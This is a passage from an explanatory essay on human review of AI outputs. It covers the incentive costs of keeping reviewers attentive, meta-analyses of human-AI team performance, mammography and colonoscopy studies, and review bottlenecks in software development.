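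His conclusion about removing people applies most clearly to tasks where the reviewer has no information that the machine lacks. The recruiters had only a short application and couldn't interview anyone or call a former employer. But a moderator who understands a local joke has information that a classifier may lack, and removing the moderator would lose it.

### The price of careful checking

Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people attentive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed that this can become very expensive, a result they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. An employer cannot see how hard a reviewer works, so pays according to whether the reviewer's decision was right.

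Suppose that examining a case costs the reviewer $0.10 worth of effort and raises the chance of correcting an error by 0.8. Examining changes the outcome only if the machine was wrong, so with a model error rate of e it raises the chance of a correct final decision by 0.8e. A reviewer who gets a bonus B for each correct decision will make the effort only if 0.8eB is at least $0.10, which requires

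B ≥ $0.125/e

At an error rate of 10%, the bonus has to be $1.25. At 0.1%, it has to be $125.

The employer pays this bonus on almost every case, because the machine is almost always right whether or not anybody checks. At an error rate of 0.1%, a careful reviewer examines 1,250 cases on average to correct one error. Reviewing those cases takes $125 worth of effort, but the employer pays about $156,000 in bonuses for them.

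Because of the paradox, a more accurate classifier can be a worse purchase. In the moderation example, suppose each wrong decision costs the platform $100, reviewers correct no errors in cases they don't examine, and they never change a correct verdict to a wrong one. If the platform pays reviewers only bonuses, its costs are as follows.

| Classifier's error rate | Bonus needed | Cost per post with careful review | Cost per post with no review |
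|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.25 | $3.23 | $10.00 |
| 5% | $2.50 | $3.48 | $5.00 |
| 3% | $4.17 | $4.74 | $3.00 |
| 0.1% | $125.00 | $125.00 | $0.10 |

The platform would rather keep classifier A, which is wrong on 10% of posts, than replace it with classifier B, which is wrong on 5%. With a classifier that is wrong on 3%, it would do best to drop review and accept the mistakes. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists the same responses for a rational firm: limit or delay better AI, prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures.

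Most of the money in the table goes to reviewers for decisions the machine got right. With classifier B, a reviewer earns almost $2.48 per post for ten cents' worth of effort. Economists call this surplus a rent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a similar effect in finance, where better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, which raises the worker's rent.

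The result depends on several assumptions that an employer might be able to avoid, one of which is that pay cannot be negative. If the employer could fine reviewers $125 for each wrong decision, a careful reviewer of the 0.1% machine would expect to lose only 2.5 cents per case, and the large bonuses would be unnecessary. But few people would accept a job that fined them $125 for one mistake on a ten-cent task.

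The paradox causes trouble only when the necessary bonus exceeds what reviewers would earn anyway. If the platform had to pay $3 per post to attract reviewers, it could make part of that wage depend on accuracy at no extra cost. Its total cost would then be $5 per post with classifier A and $4 with classifier B, so the upgrade would be worthwhile again.

More elaborate payment rules may help but can't remove the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that with a simple bonus, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/e. For any rule that rewards only observed accuracy, including a prize for a long run without mistakes, their lower limit grows with the logarithm of 1/e. Cutting the error rate e from 10% to 0.1% multiplies the limit for a simple bonus by 100, but the general limit by just 3 if reviewers care only about their average earnings. Both limits grow without bound as e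 approaches zero, so Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for catching planted errors, whose frequency the employer controls.

The calculations also assume that reviewers care only about pay and effort, but a moderator who would feel awful about leaving a threat online has a reason to look even without extra pay. Wharton asserts that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when an AI rarely fails, but this is a claim about people that the mathematics cannot establish.

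### Who benefits from the saved effort

People choose their effort rationally in both theories, but Qi and Wang's conclusion is more reassuring than Dell'Acqua's. Qi and Wang conclude that better AI lowers output only if workers overrate it. If workers underrate it, output still rises as the AI improves, but much more slowly. The theories differ in what happens to the effort people save. Qi and Wang's workers put it into more projects, while Dell'Acqua's recruiter simply works less, so the process loses that effort even when the recruiter judges the AI's precision perfectly. A moderation team could fit either theory, depending on whether its reviewers use the saved time to clear more posts.

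In Qi and Wang's theory, the firm pays for the AI on each project and the workers do not, so even workers who judge the AI correctly use it on more projects than the firm would like. Workers who underrate the AI take on fewer projects and put more effort into each, which can partly offset this overuse. Correcting their opinion of the AI might therefore reduce the firm's profit.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) also studies conflicting interests. In its model, a worker decides how often to hand a task to the AI and how hard to check the result. Access to AI can make the institution worse off, but only if the worker and the institution place different values on success, failure or effort. This can happen even though the worker has accurate beliefs and makes no errors of reasoning.

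In an illustrative example from Huang and colleagues, delegating to a less accurate AI benefits the worker but leaves the institution worse off. The worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. The worker cannot detect the AI's errors, and doing a task by hand takes 3 units of effort. Given the values the example assigns to success and failure, the worker gets a payoff of 1.5 from working by hand and 3.1 from delegating everything. The institution gets 6.6 if the worker does the task by hand, but only 4.9 if the AI does it. The institution gives more weight to the extra failures, and only part of the worker's effort counts against its payoff.

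In this theory, a worker does best by delegating either every task or none, so a small improvement in the AI can switch someone from doing all the work by hand to handing all of it over. A manager who watches for a slow decline in checking might see no warning before the switch.

### Reviewers who sign up because they need not review

All of these theories assume a fixed group of reviewers. In unpaid work, AI can also change who volunteers. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models academic peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers for journals. An invited researcher can decline, accept and read the paper, or accept and submit an AI-written report. Conscientious people find reading less of a burden. Everyone who submits a report gets some credit, and the credit for an AI-written report grows as AI gets better at sounding plausible.

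In an invented example, accepting an invitation to review a paper takes 2 units of effort, and a convincing report earns 5 units of credit. Reading the paper takes between 0 and 6 more units of effort, with researchers spread evenly across that range. Without AI, the half of researchers who need less than 3 units to read the paper accept, and all of them read it. If an AI-written report earns 40% of the credit, or 2 units, that just makes up for the effort of accepting, so the other half can accept too and submit AI reports. If they all do, the share of reviewers who read the paper drops from 100% to 50%, even though everyone who read it before still does.

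If AI improves further, the original reviewers also begin to substitute AI for their own effort. When an AI report earns 70% of the credit, only the quarter of researchers with reading costs below 1.5 still read. A journal that counted reports or willing reviewers would have seen only an improvement.

Hakobyan assumes that AI reports contain no information about a paper's quality and that better AI only makes them more convincing. If AI reports were informative, the journal would lose less, and might even gain when its human reviewers are poor. The theory therefore describes the effects of more plausible AI better than those of more accurate AI. It also applies more to volunteers than to employed moderators, who usually can't decline every post and whose employer chose them.

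Hakobyan cites a 2024 study by Liang and colleagues that found signs of AI-generated text in a meaningful fraction of recent reviews for AI conferences. Reviewers who used AI also engaged less with authors' replies. This is consistent with lower effort, but it does not show that AI drew in people who would otherwise have declined to review. To test that, a journal would need to compare who accepted invitations before and after the tools became available.

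### Theory and observation

The contracting paradox, the effects of overrating AI and the sudden jump in peer reviewers are mathematical results that show what would happen if people behaved as assumed. Dell'Acqua varied an AI's accuracy and found clear evidence that this changed how long people worked, but much weaker evidence that it changed how well they worked.

Other evidence suggests that people weigh the effort of correcting a machine. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study missed more errors when each correction took extra typing. The AI's accuracy stayed the same, so this result supports only one step of the argument. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues also attribute over-reliance on AI advice partly to people's incentives.

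Effort substitution does not explain every disappointing result. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and collaborators of hundreds of radiologists. The AI outperformed about three-quarters of them, but those who could use it did no better on average than those who couldn't. They gave its predictions some weight, but too little compared with their own judgement, whereas someone trying to save effort would rely on the AI too much. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent evidence, though both opinions often came from the same information.

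An experiment that varied pay as well as accuracy could test more directly whether reviewers choose to reduce their effort or are just inattentive. Researchers could give all reviewers the same AI with the same description, but offer some a much larger reward for each error they catch. If those reviewers catch many more errors, the others were probably holding back effort. If they don't, larger bonuses would probably waste a platform's money.

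## Whether people with AI do better than either alone

Recruiters with Dell'Acqua's stronger AI did about as well as recruiters without AI, and worse than the AI would have done alone. Researchers judge such teams by two standards. Augmentation means the pair does better than the person alone. Complementarity, also called synergy, means the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. If people alone get a share h of cases wrong, augmentation requires the residual error R to be below h, and complementarity requires R to be below both h and the model error rate e.

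In the invented moderation example, classifier A and its reviewers together made 580 mistakes in 10,000 posts, fewer than either made alone, so the team achieved complementarity. Classifier B made 500 with no reviewers. Complementarity compares a team only with its own members, so a platform that wants few mistakes also has to consider other arrangements, such as using classifier B alone.

### What the meta-analyses found

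*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams achieved augmentation but not complementarity. That average covers very different situations. The table shows how many standard deviations the teams were above or below the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

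| Group of results | Team compared with its better member | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person stronger than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be zero, although it differs significantly from the loss for decisions. The difference between tasks where people outperform the AI and tasks where the AI outperforms people is much clearer. In the earlier example, people spotting fake hotel reviews scored 69% with an AI that scored 73% alone. In the same set of experiments, people identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with an equally accurate AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the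 AI, but they did not test this.

When an AI improves until it outperforms its users, their team moves from the group with average gains to the group with average losses. The team's own score may still be rising, so this differs from the reversal in the moderation example. Suppose a classifier improves from 70% to 95% accuracy, and the team improves from 85% to 90%. The team has lost its complementarity, because it now does worse than the classifier alone, but it makes a third fewer mistakes than before. In the meta-analysis, teams also gained more over people alone when the AI was the stronger member (0.74 standard deviations).

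The stricter standard is also a little unfair to teams, because it picks the better of the person and the AI after the results are in, while a platform has to choose in advance. The higher of two noisy scores also tends to overstate how good whichever one got it is.

In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Giving people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. The meta-analysis therefore mostly covers review and advice, the arrangement that matters for moderators, and provides little evidence about other ways of sharing work.

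Newer AI has not obviously closed the gap. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its experiments from 2022–23, which might have been the start of an improvement. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who did the 2024 analysis, have since built a system of AI agents that finds papers on generative AI (AI that produces text or images), reads them and extracts the results. Their *AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Leaving out outlying experiments shrinks that loss to 0.20.

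Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so there is far less evidence on complementarity than the total suggests. For augmentation, smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. The pooled figures also combine speed, accuracy and creative quality, so a gain of 0.53 can't be converted into an error rate.

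Teams that divided the work did better by both standards in the new analysis. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, which they had not been in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas to test in experiments, since studies that differ in one respect usually differ in others. They checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 83% of the decisions about which full papers to include and found no wrong averages or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked.

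### Breast screening

In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for radiologists. Fenton and colleagues, in a 2007 paper, studied mammograms taken at 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted the software during that period. According to NEJM Clinician, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom readers correctly cleared) fell from 90.2% to 87.2% at those seven. That is 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. Contemporary OB/GYN reports that biopsies rose by 19.7%, while the rate of cancer detection didn't change.

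The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2007) objected that the loss of accuracy came from false alarms, not missed cancers, that the software was improving, and that the study could not show how many cancers readers would have missed without the software. Extra biopsies are still a harm, but the objection is relevant to why accuracy fell, because readers who had simply stopped looking should have missed more cancers. These readers may instead have accepted the software's marks too readily or become more cautious because of them. Lehman and colleagues (2015) also found no gain in accuracy from computer-aided detection with digital mammograms.

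#### When the advice is wrong

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how bad advice affects radiologists. The 27 radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The first two columns below give the scores reported by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis. The last column combines them for a set of 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions.

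| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Anyone who accepted every AI suggestion would have scored 70%. The inexperienced radiologists scored lower because they followed most of the wrong suggestions and rejected a fifth of the right ones. Rejecting right suggestions gets less attention, but it lowered their score on the whole set by about 14 percentage points.

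However, the drop from roughly 80% to 20% does not measure the harm done by the advice, because some of the 12 mammograms may just have been hard. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not compare these scores with scores from reading without AI.

A smaller study did make that comparison, having ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that with the AI, readers also looked at those cancers less often and more briefly. Skitka's students made the same error of omission, but these readers were professionals, and the study recorded where they looked. The test set contained far more AI errors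 than a real clinic would see, and ten readers are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

#### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's national screening programme that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that they had 44% less reading to do with AI.

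The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next round. If readers become careless, this rate should rise. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had planned in advance to test whether they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did. Because the confidence interval includes 1, the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

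The trial also leaves open whether the extra cancers detected would ever have harmed the women who had them, and whether AI-supported screening saves lives. No group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone, so the trial can't show whether people with AI do better than AI alone. It does show that the new process did better than the old one on the measures in the trial, which is what a health service most needs to know.

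#### Why the results differ

The reading experiments and MASAI conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments focus on cases the AI got wrong, while MASAI counts all cases. Suppose an AI flags 90% of cancers, and readers' detection rate for the other 10% falls by 32 percentage points, as it did for the ten British readers. Overall sensitivity then falls by 3.2 points. Readers make up for this if their detection rate for the cancers the AI flags rises by just 3.6 points. Overall detection can therefore improve even when readers become much less attentive.

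The work was also organised differently. Dratsch's radiologists worked alone. In MASAI, the software gave every examination a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, the most suspicious. Most of the saved reading therefore came from women at low risk.

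How much AI helps may also depend on the form of its advice. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at the marked spot, but checking a BI-RADS category means making much the same judgement again. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, but notes that none of the studies reviewed tested this.

Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, kept readers from leaning on the AI by hiding its output from them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each mammogram, and a case went to a consensus meeting if the AI's score was high enough, even when neither radiologist had picked it out. This arrangement was found to be superior to conventional reading. The radiologists could still become less careful, but only because they knew the AI was there.

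The Swedish radiologists may also have stayed alert because their decisions affected real patients. None of these trials changed one feature at a time, so we can't tell from them how much each feature contributed.

### Other reviewers and other tasks

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, studied eight professionals who score sleep recordings for arousals, the brief disruptions that help doctors diagnose sleep disorders. Experts with AI and the AI alone both did better than experts without it. The comparison favours the AI, because the researchers judged everyone by the clinical standard used to train it, and scorers at different institutions often disagree.

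The timing of the help also mattered. When experts scored a recording themselves and then used an AI that showed its reasons as a final check, their event-by-event performance was about 30% better than with an AI that gave no reasons. This took longer, and most of them preferred to have the AI from the start. The figures are rough because only eight people took part, but platforms have some reason to doubt that the workflow their reviewers prefer is also the most accurate.

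Doctors have had less success with open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The median score was 76% for doctors with access and 74% for those without, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI reasoned less accurately when a model's advice contained deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

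The rule that teams do well when the person is stronger has exceptions. Ren, Pardos and Li (2024), in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Skill Tagging Speed but Degrades Accuracy*, asked 22 students to label maths problems with the skills they required. The students found about 43% of the correct labels without the AI and 38% with its suggestions, while the AI alone found 34%. The drop in the students' accuracy was not statistically significant in so small a group. Their time per problem did fall significantly, from 44 seconds to 24 with the AI, which suggests that people may put in less effort even when the AI is inaccurate.

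Beck and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about effort from their much larger experiment with emissions figures. They write that requiring people to type in corrections reduced engagement. However, they measured how many suggestions people corrected, which fell, and not how closely people looked. Since the extra typing did not make people less accurate, "reduced engagement" may be too strong a description.

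The same experiment offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference. People may already have been trying their best, or the prize may have been too small and too unlikely to motivate them. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the economic theories, in which the reward has to justify the effort of looking.

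People's attitudes to AI predicted their results better than anything else the researchers measured. Those who had expressed doubts about AI in an earlier survey caught more errors and were more accurate overall. But most of the scored suggestions were wrong, and sceptics also rejected more of the right ones. A classifier that is right about 95% of posts would give reviewers 19 correct suggestions for every wrong one, so a platform that hired sceptics might end up with more mistakes.

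### Counting the same evidence twice

A team can do worse even if nobody puts in less effort. Suppose half of the posts on a platform break the rules. Judging a post by its text gives the right verdict 70% of the time, and judging it by the conversation around it does so 80% of the time, with independent errors. A careful reviewer reads both, goes with the conversation when the two disagree, and is right about 80% of posts.

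The platform now adds a classifier that reads only the text, so it gives the reviewer no new information. But if the reviewer treats its output as separate evidence, the text counts twice. The odds that the text points to the right answer are 7 to 3, or about 2.3. Counting the text twice squares those odds to about 5.4, which outweighs the odds of 4 for the conversation. The reviewer now follows the text when the text and the conversation conflict, and is right about only 70% of posts despite reading everything as carefully as before.

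When a person and an AI rely on some of the same evidence, the person may count it twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) expresses the benefit of an AI adviser as the value of what it adds to the person's own knowledge, minus the loss from using its advice badly. Because of correlation neglect, a person can do worse with the advice than without it, which could never happen to someone who combined the evidence perfectly.

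Suppose an upgraded classifier also uses the account's history, which the reviewer can't see, and reports its confidence. The table shows the share of correct verdicts when the history indicates the correct verdict 85% or 95% of the time.

| What the classifier reads | Classifier alone | Reviewer alone | Together, with double counting | Together, without double counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 70% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
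| Text and an 85% reliable history | 85% | 80% | 88% | 88% |
| Text and a 95% reliable history | 95% | 80% | 92% | 95% |

The weakest classifier makes the reviewer worse, the middle one helps the pair do better than either alone, and the best one would do better without the reviewer. In the last row, the reviewer wrongly overrules the classifier when the text and the conversation both contradict the history, because the reviewer counts the text twice and so overestimates the evidence against the history. Amin and colleagues prove that a similar sequence occurs in their model when the person and the AI share a moderate amount of information. If they share little, even a weak AI helps. If they share a great deal, the person should never decide with the AI's help, and the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI improves.

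In this example each upgrade makes the team more accurate, so correlation neglect predicts trouble with weak AI, whereas the moderation story predicts it with strong AI. Upgrades can still backfire if the new classifier provides less information that the reviewer lacks. A classifier that reads only the account history and is right 75% of the time would lift the team to about 84%. Replacing it with one that reads only the conversation and is right 80% of the time would drop the team back to 80%, because the new classifier adds nothing to what the reviewer already knows. This would happen even if the reviewer weighed all the evidence correctly.

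Most of the evidence from practice comes from the radiologist experiment by Moehring and his collaborators, described earlier. Wharton reports that double counting hurt radiologists when the AI was uncertain, and that Moehring thinks a slightly weaker AI could help them more if it used information they didn't already have.

### What would refute the claim about better AI

The general claim is that reviewers check less, and catch a smaller share of the same errors, when their AI is more accurate. To test this as a universal rule, researchers could give reviewers two versions of an AI that differ only in accuracy and show everyone the same wrong outputs. The rule would be false if reviewers with the more accurate version checked just as closely and caught just as many of those errors. Showing that it isn't even a common tendency would take similar results from several kinds of work, over periods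 long enough for reviewers to learn how reliable their AI is.

Most of the studies above can't do this, because they varied whether people had AI and not how good it was.

| Study | What differed | Did the AI's overall quality differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues | Facilities with and without the software | No |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Right and wrong suggestions from the same supposed AI | No |
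| British eye-tracking study | The same readers with and without prompts | No |
| MASAI | AI support, and the number of readers per examination | No |
| Kraft and colleagues | No AI, or AI with and without reasons, early or late | No |
| Ren and colleagues | Students with and without suggestions | No |
| Beck and colleagues | The first three suggestions all right or all wrong | Only at the start |

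MASAI refutes the stronger claim that adding AI to a careful process must make it worse. It does not show whether the Swedish radiologists would have looked less closely with better software. The absence of harm in large trials is also weaker evidence than it might be because, as Sánchez notes, researchers usually design trials to detect benefits rather than harms.

Beck's experiment comes closest to testing whether reliable AI makes people check less. Participants first saw AI suggestions that were either perfect or very poor, then all judged the same seven suggestions. The early quality made no meaningful difference to how many errors they caught, which counts against the idea that reviewers quickly relax with a machine that seems reliable. But the whole task took about nine minutes on average, and the lapses that Parasuraman and colleagues recorded took about 20 minutes to appear. The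 recruiter experiment and the game with an updated AI varied quality for longer. In both, people changed how they worked, but neither experiment showed that a better AI made them stop checking.

Screening programmes already face software upgrades. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms, without radiologists taking part. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. The upgrade thus improved the software mainly on cancers that radiologists were already finding.

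## Effects on workload, skills and training data

An upgrade can lower the moderation team's residual error, R, and still do damage elsewhere. It might send more disputed removals to the people who handle appeals, or corrupt the data the platform will use to train its next classifier. R does not measure these effects because it covers only the reviewed decisions, and only at the time of review.

### Displaced workload

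When a machine speeds up one step of a process, more work reaches the next step. This extra work is called displaced workload. Unless that step gets more staff, the work waits, or the people there spend less time on each item or let some through unchecked.

Delays grow well before the later step runs out of capacity. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, items arrive at random and each takes a random amount of time to process. The average item leaves 1/(b − a) days after it arrives, where a is the number of items that arrive per day and b is the number the reviewer could clear per day. If a reviewer can clear 50 items a day, an increase in arrivals from 40 to 45 a day, or one eighth, doubles the average delay from a tenth of a day to a fifth.

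Software companies are a good place to look for this, because AI has sped up writing code more than checking it. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can inspect and comment on before the changes merge into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

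| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests that merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. If the shares in the table cover the same months as this growth, the number of pull requests that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold, while the number that received a written comment rose by about two-thirds, much less than the total.

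Code quality did not obviously suffer. Programmers can revert, or undo, a merged change that causes trouble, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, and He and colleagues point out that these measures miss outages and code that has become hard to maintain. The lost reviews may also have rarely caught anything, or the AI reviewers may have replaced them well. The study is good evidence that the work moved to reviewers, but much weaker evidence that this harmed anyone.

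Reviewers apparently commented less because they were short of time, rather than because they trusted AI-written code and became complacent. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the company's "created by AI" label were about as likely to get a human review as the others, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. This suggests that reviewers cut back on all pull requests, as people do when a shared queue gets too long. The evidence is not conclusive, because the company may have applied the label mainly to safer changes.

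The company eventually shortened the delays by sending fewer changes through careful review. Before the rise, 90% of the merged pull requests that received written comments were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The time for all pull requests fell much further because a growing share of them skipped careful review, so a manager who looked only at average speed would have concluded that the bottleneck was gone.

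Evidence from other projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it studied drew more comments on average than those from people. These findings can both be true because a few long discussions can raise the average even if most pull requests get no explicit review. Comparing AI-written with human-written changes is a poor test for displaced workload because the same reviewers handle both. If AI doubles the number of changes awaiting review, human-written changes get less attention too.

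*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks work from commits (saved batches of changes) to releases (packaged versions that users can install). It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compares those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools made 180% more commits, but they worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases.

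Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human work, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. To see what that implies, suppose that a finished product needs code x and human effort y in equal measure, and that both start at 1. With this elasticity,

output = (½x⁻³ + ½y⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights for code and human effort are invented, but any weights would put a ceiling on output.

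More releases are still a gain, so these results show that speeding up one step helps less than it seems to, not that it makes the whole process worse. The queue may also have moved outside the companies. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

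A classifier can displace work in the same way. Suppose a platform used to review only the posts that users reported, and then buys a classifier that scans every post. Reviewers have far more flagged posts to check and may start to skim, which would lower their correction rate c even if they trust the classifier no more than before. Telling them to be more sceptical would not help, because they would be skimming for lack of time.

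### A harder mix of cases

Review rates can also fall because the mix of work changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed pull requests at 224 organisations. Among the developers it calls fleet operators, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In a fixed set of active repositories (where projects store their code), it fell only to about 40%, so roughly half of the apparent decline came from changes in the set of repositories. AI-written pull requests also had a lower review rate than others, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may have caused it.

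The same problem affects measures of accuracy. When a platform automates its easiest cases, the cases left for people are harder on average. Because of this change in case mix, people make more mistakes per case even if they are as skilled as before.

Suppose a platform's reviewers judge 10,000 posts, of which 8,000 are easy and 2,000 are hard. They judge 98% of the easy posts and 70% of the hard ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of 92.4%. The platform then hands the easy posts to a classifier, which gets 99% of them right. The reviewers now see only hard posts, so their accuracy drops to 70%, but the total number of mistakes falls from 760 to 680.

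If reviewers' accuracy falls by more than 22 points, a manager can check whether they have lost their skills or stopped trying by comparing their accuracy on the same kind of post before and after the change. If the reviewers had scored 66% on the hard posts instead of 70%, the total fall would be 26.4 points, of which the new mix of posts would explain 22.4 and worse judgement at most 4. Even those 4 points might not reflect worse judgement, because "hard" posts can become harder as users invent new ways around the rules.

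The mix of easy and hard cases also affects staffing. If an easy post takes 10 seconds to review and a hard one takes a minute, the original 10,000 posts take about 56 hours, and the 2,000 hard ones take about 33. The classifier therefore handles 80% of the posts but removes only 40% of the reviewers' work. If a platform cut its review team by 80%, each remaining reviewer would have three times as much work as before, which might well make them less accurate.

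### Deskilling

People who do a task with a machine get less practice at doing it alone, and may eventually get worse at it, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. In the moderation team, this deskilling would raise h, the share of posts people get wrong without help. The platform might not find out until the classifier broke down and the reviewers had to work without it. But the correction rate could fall before then, since spotting a classifier's errors takes many of the same skills.

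The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen. A trial at the centres switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

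In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies. That was about 3 points higher than in colonoscopies done without AI during the same months, but about 3 points lower than before the AI arrived, although chance could explain the fall. If using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, a trial's comparison group does worse than ordinary practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI for this reason.

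#### Objections to the study

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes between the two periods may have affected the results. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the centres introduced AI to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas.

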